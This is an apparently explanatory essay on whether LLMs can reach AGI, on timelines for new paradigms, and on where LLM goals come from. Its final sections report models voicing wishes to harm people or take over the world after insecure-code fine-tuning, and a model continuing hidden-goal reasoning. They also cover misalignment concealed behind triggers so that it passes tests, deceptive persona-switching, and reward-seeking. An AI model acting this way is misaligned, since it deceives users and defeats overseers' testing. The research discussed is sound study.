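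*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that METR's curve can't establish that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half carry 1%. Nearly all the successes on hour-long tasks will be on the easier kind, so the overall failure rate per minute will seem to fall with task length even though no agent became more reliable during any task. Zhao also compares repeated runs. If every task had a constant failure rate, an agent would be as likely to succeed on two runs of a one-hour task as on one run of a two-hour task. In METR's older data, the five frontier models succeeded on both runs of the shorter task more often than on one run of a task twice as long. This could mean that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on, or just that human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for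 an AI. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian, from the same data, that repeated runs of a model on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. An agent that fails the same task every time is more likely to lack a particular skill or piece of knowledge than to have had bad luck on individual steps. In that case, it matters how easily the agent could learn what it lacks.

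### Learning from little experience

People seem to have much higher sample efficiency than AI systems, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of experience. In Transformer's article, the writer reports needing 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a licence in Florida, which is 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, well over 100,000 times as far, and billions in simulation, but it still sometimes drives in inexplicable circles.

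Game-playing programs show a similar gap. In *The AI Race*, Sublime (2024) calculates how long a person would need to play all the games that DeepMind's programs trained on. AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II, trained for the equivalent of 200 years. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself, trained for the equivalent of 44,750 years. At first, AlphaStar could play only one of StarCraft II's three sides, and only on maps it knew, while even a weak human player can cope with a new map.

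None of these systems is an LLM. If they are evidence against anything, it is neural networks in general, including David Silver's approach, which he wants to rely entirely on AI learning from its own experience. The comparison also leaves out that a learner driver has spent some 16 years watching things move, with eyes and a brain that evolution suited to the job. Adam Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. An LLM also gets a head start from pretraining, and can often learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

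A system can need far more examples than a person to learn a task and still end up better at it than anyone. AlphaGo Zero did this at Go because it could quickly play millions of games against itself. Developers also pay for the training only once and can then run as many copies as they have hardware for. Needing so many examples is a serious obstacle where experience is slow, expensive or rare. No company can collect ten million examples of running a hospital through an epidemic, or of working in a scientific field that is only a year old.

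### World models inside text predictors

A system with an accurate model of a situation needs less experience, because it can work out what would happen instead of having to see it. LeCun and others doubt that predicting text produces good enough models. People who disagree with them usually cite the Othello network from the first section, which used its internal picture of the board to play. The evidence usually cited in support of the doubt is the New York transformer, which had an impossible map of the city even though it gave accurate directions.

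These results are fairly consistent. An Othello board has 64 squares and a few exact rules, and nearly every move provides information about them. A city has thousands of junctions, and a network can predict ordinary journeys without mapping every junction correctly. Errors in its map would cause failures only when something unusual happened, such as the closure of a main road. So learning to predict well can produce a good world model but doesn't guarantee one, and testing only ordinary cases won't show whether the model is good. Both networks were also specialised, and very different from today's LLMs in size and training. They show what next-token prediction can produce, but are much weaker evidence of how good a map of New York Claude or GPT-6 Astra contains.

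Systems designed as world models have the same problem. Google's Genie 3 generates interactive scenes from a text prompt, but an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, a start-up that also builds world models, admits that worlds generated by Genie 3 and by its own model can look perfect from above but "fall apart" when someone tries to drive through them. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model start-up Odyssey, compared current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. World models may improve as quickly as LLMs did, but their developers need huge amounts of first-person video of everyday tasks, which is much harder to get than text. No world model has yet been shown to understand the world better than an LLM does in all respects.

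### The sealed box

Steven Byrnes says that LLMs capture deep and wide knowledge, but he expects them to fall short because of what they can't add to it. In the discussion under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), he imagines sealing millions of LLMs in a box with a virtual world inside and leaving them for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it would be impossible for LLMs as we know them to develop new sciences and technologies there, each built on earlier ones. Humanity did this with the brains it already had in the Pleistocene and without training data from outside.

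The LLMs would have to store their discoveries, which they could do by writing them down and reading them back, as today's agents do with their notes. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, Byrnes argues against this and proposes a test. An LLM would be trained on text with every trace of linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He predicts that the model would be unable to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Ideas in linear algebra build on one another, and someone who has never met a matrix can't make sense of a sentence about eigenvectors. A network has a limited number of layers, so it can work through only so many of these ideas while producing one token, and it starts again with the same weights for the next. A human student can build up the ideas over many days because her brain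 changes as she learns.

One commenter replied that written reasoning overcomes the limit. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a good explanation, and build on that explanation when it reads it back. The stored keys and values for that passage would work much like changed weights, and RL could train the model to write explanations that suit its own layers. Byrnes answered that such notes are no different from a textbook. If no textbook can teach the subject to a network in a single pass, the model's own notes can't either. The commenter conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning but thought further scaling might well fix it. He added that automating AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, since researchers can still find plenty of easy improvements using existing concepts.

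Another commenter asked whether competent adults who forgot everything after an hour couldn't still invent nearly anything, if they took obsessive enough notes. Byrnes thinks they couldn't, because it takes longer than an hour to get comfortable with a new set of ideas. However good the notes were, nobody would ever understand the ideas well enough to add to them.

This part of the dispute is empirical, but as far as Byrnes knows, nobody has run his experiment. A fair version would be hard to arrange because linear algebra is used throughout modern physics, statistics and computing, and a model trained without all of that material might fail simply because it was weak. The FrontierMath result doesn't settle the question, because a very hard problem can still be solvable with concepts already in textbooks.

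Discoveries can instead be kept in the weights, but then something has to decide which ideas the system should learn. If a model trains on whatever it judges correct, some of its mistakes will go into the weights and the next round of thinking will build on them. Byrnes expects that after enough rounds the system's output would become nonsense. This is LeCun's argument on a longer timescale, and the answer is similar, which is that the system needs a check that doesn't depend on its own judgment. One commenter pointed to a 2026 method from the company Sakana AI, in which a second network turns a document into a small update to an LLM's weights almost instantly. This makes storing ideas faster but doesn't help determine which ones are worth keeping.

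RL could provide such a check. A program can verify a proof, and a virtual laboratory can show whether an engine runs, so LLMs in the box could learn from results. Commenters also suggested learning from surprising observations, or having the model judge each update by its existing knowledge and values. Byrnes agrees that learning from results could work, but argues that after enough of it, the system's abilities would come from pursuing outcomes, and what it took from human writing would fade. He thinks a new paradigm is the more likely route to superintelligence, but allows that someone might get there by modifying LLMs.

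So even if Byrnes is right about the box, he hasn't shown that a system built on an LLM can't surpass people. His argument is strong against an LLM that has frozen weights or learns only from its own unchecked judgments, but much weaker against a system that begins as an LLM and keeps learning from results. People disagree about how far existing models have gone in that direction. Byrnes, citing several papers from 2025, credits pretraining with almost all of their abilities, and a commenter objected that RL has since become a growing part of training. Byrnes did say it might trouble him if RL produced results that the pretrained model would have had a chance of around 1 in 10^100 of producing, even with the cleverest sampling.

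### Adding symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks neural networks are missing a different ingredient, symbolic reasoning. A symbolic program stores facts explicitly, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin", and applies rules to them the same way every time. In the 1970s, AI researchers built symbolic medical programs by interviewing doctors and writing down hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the programs' reasoning, but the programs broke easily and lacked everything the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. Neurosymbolic AI combines the two approaches. A neural network handles language and other messy input, and a symbolic part stores, retrieves and compares the facts. An LLM that has read about the allergy can still recommend penicillin, but a rule that checks each prescription against a stored list of allergies would catch the mistake, as long as the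 list is right.

In the GPT-3 era, Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, put the chance that AI needed a paradigm shift at 90%, and the chance that symbols would have to be part of it at 80%. He was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had said 60% and 34%. Marcus cited the BIG-bench study, which found that larger models improved steadily at some tasks and hardly at all at others. He called such failures evidence rather than proof.

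Marcus's forecast is hard to judge. He promised to admit he was wrong if a later GPT that was "just bigger" could follow novels and films and answer subtle questions about them. Today's models aren't just bigger, because developers have also added RL, tools and stored notes. Marcus also said he would count it as a paradigm shift if the LLM became one component of a larger system that could read and write explicit statements in memory. An agent that saves facts to a file and runs code to check its sums at least partly meets that description. Marcus can fairly claim that pure scaling wasn't enough. His opponents can reply that most of the system's ability still comes from the LLM, which writes the symbolic code itself.

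Marcus is still skeptical. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports him arguing, three years after ChatGPT's release, that LLMs lack world models and can't be relied on to obey even an instruction not to make things up. The 2026 test scores came later and are hard to reconcile with the idea that LLMs have stalled. But they don't resolve his complaint about reliability, because a model can solve nearly every problem in a hard exam and still invent a reference.

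Yuan Cao's start-up, Unreasonable Labs, is trying to build a hybrid of an LLM and symbolic methods. Cao compares an LLM to a net in which more data and more parameters make the mesh finer but always leave holes. He argues that people keep revising a web of concepts, which is how they came up with ideas like number and entropy, while an LLM with fixed weights can only recombine what it has stored. The company's main example is a design for a strong, flexible and light sheet, based on the scales of a butterfly's wing. But Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem, and the result looked passable to them as laypeople. Scientists had also been publishing on such structures for decades. The example is therefore weak evidence that adding symbols overcomes the limits Cao describes. Even if it does, the hybrid would still be a system built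 on a language model.

### What researchers expect

Expert opinion is hard to use here because the experts are often answering different questions. Marcus reported in the GPT-3 era that Andrey Kurenkov, then a Stanford doctoral student, thought a paradigm shift was almost certainly necessary because GPT-3 had no external memory. Developers have since given LLMs external memory, which few people would call a paradigm shift. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and that AI is now back in an age of research. His claim is about where the next gains will come from, and those sources could include better ways to train LLMs.

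Hassabis's estimate of even odds that one or two big ideas are missing is probably the most useful of these statements, because he runs a laboratory that works on both LLMs and world models. He also said that existing techniques might reach AGI "with some innovation", so his two possibilities differ in how big an innovation has to be. All of these are the views of individuals, many with a company or a reputation at stake, and they are no substitute for a poll of the field. They do show that someone can expect LLMs to keep improving and still doubt that they are enough. According to Transformer, it is increasingly likely that LLMs will cross some threshold of general intelligence before any rival is ready, partly because the companies building them intend to use them to develop better AI.

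## If a different design is needed, how soon could it appear, and who could build it?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that if LLMs can't become AGI, AGI is a long way off. He argues that the timing depends on how much would have to change. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, the modern way of training networks with many layers. If so, the missing advance might be as big as the transformer, which dates from 2017, or at most as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010.

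### The Lindy calculation

To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a certain time will last about as long again. Here, what has lasted is the gap since the last advance of a given size. Suppose that today is a random moment in that gap, that a years of it have passed, and that T years remain. The fraction already gone, a/(a + T), is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance that the next advance comes within t years is

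P(T ≤ t) = t/(a + t)

The formula reproduces Alexander's figures, though he doesn't write it down. The chance is 25% when t = a/3 and 50% when t = a. The table applies the formula to four landmarks on his list, but he does the calculation only for the transformer and deep learning.

| An advance as big as | Years since | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
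| Written reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 177 years |

Alexander stresses the 25% column. He argues that three to five years is about as long as people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take, so even someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm can't rule it out around 2030. That seems right, but the same formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years, so it isn't a reason to expect AGI soon.

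The biggest assumption is the choice of row. Yann LeCun, who wants to keep deep learning and replace LLMs, can accept Alexander's middle rows. Someone who thinks layered networks were a mistake would need the bottom row, which gives a 25% chance within 20 years. The formula also estimates the wait for any advance of the right size, and that advance might not supply what LLMs lack. If each transformer-sized advance had a 50% chance of supplying it, the 25% chance within three years would fall to about 13%.

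The exact dates matter less. Dating deep learning from 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet appeared, would be just as reasonable and would only move its 25% point from 5.3 years to 4.7. Hindsight is a more serious problem. In 2017 the transformer was a better way to translate English into German, and few people would have put it on a list like this one. The next advance may already be described in a paper, using a method that nobody has scaled up.

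Alexander expects the wait to be shorter than the formula implies. A field should slow down as its easy discoveries are used up, but he thinks that fields usually attract enough new researchers to make up for this. AI has attracted them at an unprecedented rate, and AI systems will soon add to the effort. Suppose, for example, that research effort has doubled every three years since 2017 and will keep doing so, and that Lindy's law applies to total effort instead of calendar time. There would then be a 25% chance of a transformer-sized advance within about 13 months, and a 50% chance in less than three years.

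But that calculation counts every AI researcher as looking for a successor to LLMs. Alexander says the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs still turn more computing power into better results. If most newcomers work on LLMs, effort on alternatives has grown more slowly than the field. The wait could then be longer than the Lindy figure, so calling that figure "a useful upper bound", as he does, seems too strong.

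He expects little delay once someone discovers the new design. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist. He thinks that if LLMs ever stopped improving, the companies would spend a few confused months trying out proposals they already had, and progress would then resume. That would require one of those proposals to work, because computing power wouldn't be enough without a suitable design.

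### Byrnes's forecast

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes tends to say that the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, while stressing that nobody knows. For an advance the size of deep learning, the Lindy formula gives a 24% chance that it arrives in under 5 years and a 39% chance that it takes more than 25, so Byrnes gives the range between them much more weight than the formula does. Because of where he thinks the research stands now, he doubts that the next paradigm will arrive in less than five years, but he doesn't rule it out, since LLMs went from almost nothing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

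Byrnes differs from Alexander mainly on what happens once the new design starts to work. He expects a brain-like design and guesses, from his view of what the brain computes, that one consumer gaming graphics card could train a system to human level and run it at human speed. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the computation developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations, so a thousandth would be around 2 × 10^22. In practice, he expects researchers to use about ten Nvidia H100 data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks.

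Byrnes thinks the human effort would be small too, with 0 to 30 person-years of work separating the first clearly impressive system from superintelligence. He thinks that work could take anywhere from no time to two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on LLMs, puts millions of person-years into the same gap. Byrnes's estimate is lower because he thinks LLMs get useful abilities early by imitating people, then struggle to go beyond what people know. He expects a system that learns from scratch to be unimpressive for a long time, as AlphaZero was early in its training, but whatever finally brought it up to human level would soon take it further.

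If these numbers are right, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. Governments that monitored every giant data centre would miss most of these groups. The research would also be very hard to stop, since Byrnes thinks it consists mainly of people experimenting with small models and publishing the results.

An obvious objection is that ideas this valuable rarely go undiscovered. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare for technologies with a huge profit at stake, but he offers a few exceptions, such as wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. He also points out that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. His best evidence is the human cortex, which uses a learning method that works but that nobody understands. The cortex shows that there is a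 method to find, but not that computer chips could run it with little compute, and decades of failure to work it out are also a reason to expect further failure.

LLMs might also reach superintelligence before any rival design is ready. Byrnes doesn't believe they will, and says everyone will find out quite soon.

A commenter on the post disputes its estimates of compute and effort. The commenter expects people to build worse versions of the new design first, run them on big clusters and combine them with LLMs, so progress would look fairly continuous. In the commenter's view, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone would have used far more hardware to train a system that automates much of AI research. LLMs also have a simple core, which the commenter thinks a 30-page guide could explain, but they still took years of work to get where they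 are.

Byrnes replies that progress would be slow only if some bottleneck let a system do impressive work yet kept it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one. Once researchers understand the brain in outline, they could turn to some 100,000 neuroscience papers for the remaining tricks. The commenter suggests that the bottleneck could be efficiency. An early version might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in learning, and reducing that would take a while. If Byrnes's estimate for the brain is right, that is about as much computation as it took to train GPT-4. The first builders would then be companies that could afford to train a GPT-4, and the tens of thousands of small groups would come later.

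The commenter seems more likely to be right. The first versions of most technologies are inefficient, and companies with idle data centres would have good reason to run an inefficient one. For Byrnes to be right, an efficient version would have to arrive almost as soon as any version works.

### Could AI systems find it?

If LLMs become good enough researchers, they might design their own successor. Adam Marblestone told the publication Transformer that scaling might not solve continual learning directly, but that a scaled-up model "might invent a way" to solve it. He doesn't expect this soon, because he thinks it will be too hard for LLMs to get outside the current paradigm.

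AI systems can already improve a network design. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, gave LLM agents a library of about 100 papers on linear attention and had them propose, code and test variations on DeltaNet, a network built around the delta rule. The system ran 1,773 experiments on tiny models. Its best design, at 1.3 billion parameters, beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 percentage points across 14 tests. Mamba2, a state-space design by human researchers, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. An LLM traced about half of the system's ideas to the human papers and most of the rest to its own earlier experiments. It classed only 10.1% as original, and only 6.6% among the 105 best designs, which mostly recombined well-tested parts.

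More recent agents are more efficient. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra, each given a background in a different discipline, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. After training only 63 candidate designs, the agents improved on Gated DeltaNet-2, a later relative of DeltaNet, by adding a second, simpler memory and updating it before the main one. The improvement held up at 1.3 billion parameters, but the gain on finding facts hidden in long texts shrank from 4 percentage points to 0.4. Agents without the different backgrounds made no progress after their 22nd attempt out of 80. Liu and colleagues ran each version of the team only once, so luck could explain some of that difference.

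AI agents' findings depend heavily on the goals people give them. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine goals, such as using less memory or fewer parameters, with at most ten minutes of training per attempt. Agents told to shrink the model reinvented the looped transformer, which uses fewer parameters because it reuses layers. The best of these agents cut a 50-million-parameter model to 13 million while keeping its predictions above a set standard. Many of the 32 findings resemble work human researchers are already doing.

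The rules of the search also affect how well it works. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) left one agent to redesign an image-recognition network for about ten weeks. One early idea produced roughly 80% of its gain on a standard set of small images. The agent then got stuck for dozens of experiments, until the researchers gave it access to the literature and let it change more of the code. The agent had to keep any change that helped and undo any that didn't. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of its tendency to make small changes to this rule, though their evidence comes from a single run.

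Such rules are a particular problem for finding a new paradigm. Xu and colleagues' system rejected any design whose training loss fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's, on the assumption that the network had access to the answers. Liu and colleagues rejected designs that took 20% longer per training step than the one they started from. These rules are sensible when the aim is a slightly better linear-attention layer, but they would also reject a very large improvement or a slow early version of something much better. Byrnes expects a new design to be useless until it has learned a great deal on its own, and such a design would always fail a ten-minute test.

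So these experiments can't show that AI systems are unable to find a new paradigm, because nobody asked the systems to look for one. Broader tests are less encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A review, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), cites a finding that research agents explore a narrower range of questions than people do. Two papers are a small sample, and agents are improving quickly, but finding a new paradigm consists mostly of the kind of work the agents did badly.

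Byrnes has two answers to the idea that LLMs will discover the new design. First, he predicts that they will only be useful tools, like Google or the programming library PyTorch. Agents that propose ideas, test them and build on each other's results already do more than that, though they haven't yet left the paradigm they started in. Second, he argues that it hardly matters who makes the discovery, because his worry is about the world after the new design exists, which would be just as dangerous if an LLM had found it.

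### Who is paying for the alternatives

Investors have put billions of dollars into other designs. According to Transformer, David Silver raised over $1 billion in April 2026 for his start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. AMI Labs, LeCun's world-model company, raised a similar amount without any plans to earn revenue, and World Labs raised $1 billion at a reported valuation of $5 billion. Odyssey raised $310 million, and Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs raised $13.5 million.

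The three largest sums come to a little over $3 billion. Google's $2.7 billion deal for Noam Shazeer and his colleagues was nearly as large, and it didn't pay for any chips. The start-ups' totals don't include big companies' own spending on alternatives, such as the work on world models at Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Some companies may also not merit the "world model" label. AMI's own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in March that within six months every company would be using it to raise funds.

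How much this funding gap matters depends on how much computing power the new design needs. If it needs as much video as world models do, a company with a billion dollars will find it hard to outspend Google. If Alexander is right that the data centres are ready for whatever comes next, the LLM companies could adopt a rival's discovery within months of its publication. If Byrnes is right, a few researchers with ten chips could build it first without having to raise any money.

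## Where do the goals of a language model come from?

An LLM's goals come from its training rather than from code that someone writes. During pretraining, the network learns to predict text, most of it written by people who wanted something, so predicting them well requires representing what they wanted. When developers then have the network generate text, it behaves much like the people it learned to predict, and later training determines which of them it will resemble. This account explains a lot about today's models, but it is less clear how well it will apply as developers do more reinforcement learning.

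### From predicting people to acting like them

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, illustrate the idea with a story in *The Persona Selection Model*. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he wants it too. David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue a story like this plausibly, a network needs some representation of what David wants and what Linda believes. They call a character that a network can simulate in this way a persona.

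Representing David's ambition is different from acting on it, and Steven Byrnes describes in *Foom & Doom 2* how one turns into the other. In pretraining, the network learns to give "a" a high probability in contexts where the next letter is "a". In use, a program picks the next token according to those probabilities, so the network now produces the "a" that it used to predict. Byrnes calls this a magical transmutation of observations into behaviour, because it happens without any desire to imitate. People, by contrast, imitate only when they want to. A teenager may take up skateboarding because someone she admires does it, and avoid it if someone she despises does.

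A language model picks up human-like habits and desires along with the behaviour it learns from text, though imperfectly. Much of that text is fiction or raw data, and a network can respond to an unfamiliar situation in ways that few people would. Byrnes's examples include the death threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made in its early days.

A network that has had only pretraining, which researchers call a base model, can write David's lines or Linda's equally well. To make it act as an assistant, developers format the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant and have the network write the assistant's side. In 2021, Anthropic researchers got a rudimentary assistant by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question. Later training adjusts the weights to bring the assistant's lines closer to what the developers want. According to the persona selection model,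 this training mostly refines the network's picture of one character, the Assistant, whose traits and goals explain most of what the finished product does.

Some odd behaviour is easy to explain this way. Anthropic researchers wrote the first few words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, about hiding its secret goal, and the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably didn't reward an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in stories about AI taking over the world. Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

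These are anecdotes, and the evidence from inside the networks is better. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and others, who found a direction in a network's internal activity that seems to encode being an AI assistant. The Assistant is at one end of it, close to helpful human professionals. The same direction already exists in the base models, where it seems to represent such professionals. Similarly, *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple classifiers detected emotion in a text as well from the internal activity of base models as from that of versions trained to follow instructions.

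Later training adds some internal features that pretraining did not produce. According to *The persona selection model*, the forum version of the same essay, one team found that under 1% of the features it examined were specific to the later-trained model, and such features often concern refusals or questions about the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues warn that the features researchers can interpret may come disproportionately from pretraining, which would make the true share of new features higher.

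### Emergent misalignment

The persona account has been most useful for explaining a surprising result. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained LLMs on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, as expected, but also gave toxic answers to ordinary questions unrelated to programming. Some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It did not appear when the team trained the models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material.

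*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeats the experiment on four model families, two from OpenAI and two newer ones from Qwen. Each family had three versions: the original, one fine-tuned on insecure code, and one fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. Each version answered each of Betley's eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o scored how aligned the answers were. Scores fell after the insecure-code training in all four families, so the effect isn't limited to one model, although eight questions and a single AI judge are a narrow test.

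Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would give the answers in the training data. On the simplest version of their view, fine-tuning works like updating on evidence:

P(character | answers) ∝ P(character) × P(answers | character)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network initially assigns a 98% probability to the Assistant being competent and decent, 1.5% to it being careless and 0.5% to it being malicious. A decent programmer slips a security hole into unsuspecting users' code 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 50%. After three insecure answers, the malicious character has 84% of the probability and the decent one about 0.1%. The malicious character also has opinions about humanity, which now appear in unrelated conversations, such as ones about dinner parties. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have supplied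 it about equally often, so the probabilities would have barely changed.

Developers use that last point in a technique called inoculation prompting, in which they change the training prompts so that the unwanted behaviour counts as following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. The shift in character also need not involve malice. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, as if the speaker lived in the 19th century.

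There is also direct evidence for the mechanism. Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Marks and colleagues, found a feature inside GPT-4o that was more active in the misaligned versions. They could increase the misbehaviour by strengthening the feature, or reduce it by weakening the feature. The same feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary pretraining text, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a villainous persona the model already had.

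Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that all fine-tuning is updating on evidence. Repairs based on that idea can also mislead. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment, so that it appears only when the context contains a trigger. A developer could run the usual tests, find nothing wrong and release the model.

### Is anything behind the character?

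If the Assistant's goals are the only ones in the system, developers can focus on making those goals good. Critics have long suspected that the system has other goals too. A popular internet drawing shows an LLM as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, holding up a smiling mask. In that picture, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves those goals. At the other extreme, the network is more like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own.

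Marks and colleagues also describe a possibility in between. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case both characters tell the truth, but the system still deceives its users. A simple switching mechanism like this could in effect pursue a goal that none of the characters has, such as keeping users engaged.

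One of their experiments shows that some of the Assistant's preferences also affect what the network writes for other speakers. They wrote a message in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a dice problem if a coin lands heads, and a request for a program to poison a city's water if it lands tails. They stopped just before the user gave the result and let the network finish the sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Over many variants of this test, the base model gave both outcomes about even chances, so the preference came from later training. This falls well short of showing that the network is a shoggoth with goals of its own. When the same researchers gave a later Claude model a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat layout, it continued the text as if it came from a programmer's notebook file and showed no sign of having goals.

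Philosophers disagree about what it means for a network to take on a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views: the network really has the character's mental states, it simulates the character, or it generates the character as fiction. The paper defends the third view, but claims only that it explains the same data with fewer theoretical commitments, so the choice among the three makes little difference to predicting what a model will do.

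*The behavioral selection model*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, offers a rival account that starts from the training process rather than the library of characters. Training keeps whatever patterns of thought lead to behaviour that gets those patterns reinforced. A model that cares about the user and a model that cares only about its score may do the same thing in every graded task, and training then can't distinguish them. Redwood's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that seeking reward is a natural result of training because it is a simple goal and needs no roundabout reasoning. A model that wants to help people must work out that passing the test will serve that end, whereas a model that wants to pass the test can skip that step.

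The two accounts are compatible. Pretraining makes some characters much easier for training to reach than others, and the reward then favours those that score well. The outcome depends on how strongly training optimises for the reward.

### Counting the bits

Byrnes has a way of estimating this, based on an example that he admits is partly made up. A user asks an LLM for a difficult mathematical proof. A network with random weights would produce a correct one with probability 10^-50. Pretraining raises that to 0.1%, preference training to 1% and RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to 30%. The contribution of each stage in bits is the number of times that it doubles the probability:

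bits = log₂(probability after / probability before)

| Stage | Probability before | Probability after | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 10^-50 | 0.1% | 156 |
| Preference training | 0.1% | 1% | 3 |
| RLVR | 1% | 30% | 5 |

By Byrnes's own numbers, pretraining supplies about 95% of the total, which is slightly less favourable to his argument than the 99% he gives in his summary. He concludes that when an LLM does impressive things, it is mostly because a person would have done them in similar circumstances, and that later training favours some of the patterns it learned from people over others.

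The exact share of the bits that pretraining supplies means very little, because it depends on the length of the proof. A probability of 10^-50 is roughly the chance of guessing ten tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000, but a real proof runs to hundreds of tokens. The chance of guessing a particular 500-token proof is about 10^-2,500. With that as the starting point, pretraining would supply 99.9% of the bits but would be no more important to the model's goals.

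A more serious objection is that the calculation measures how hard it was to find competent behaviour, not what goals that competence serves. Most of those 156 bits account for language, notation and mathematics, which a model needs whatever its goals. Preference training and RLVR together contribute only about eight bits, but that is enough to multiply a probability by about 300. If a scheming character wrote one in a thousand of the base model's answers, eight bits in its favour would raise its share to about 30%.

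Such small pushes do seem to have large effects. The insecure-code experiments changed a model's attitude to humanity with a dataset far smaller than the one used in pretraining. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, an essay by a critic who broadly accepts the persona account, notes that an extremely small weight change can get a base model to reason step by step. It also suggests that a few dozen examples might point a model at what people mean by "good".

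So the objection is right that the 95% figure doesn't imply that a model's goals must be 95% human. But Byrnes's calculation does help to show how much a few bits of training can change. Eight bits can bring out a character that was already fairly likely. Training would have to supply about 164 bits, as much as everything in the table put together, to bring out a goal that the base model would have acted on once in 10^50 tries. As long as later training supplies only a few bits, it will mostly select characters that someone could have written.

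### Does RL add anything new?

Whether RLVR really contributes so little is a matter of dispute. The best-known evidence that it does comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of the same models on mathematics, and made similar comparisons for code and for problems with pictures. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right. For a model that gets a given problem right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of that is

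1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model can solve 70 of the 100 problems on a test, but each only 3% of the time. After RLVR, the model solves 50 of the problems 80% of the time and the rest never. With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 2% and the trained model 40%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model scores 69% and the trained model 50%.

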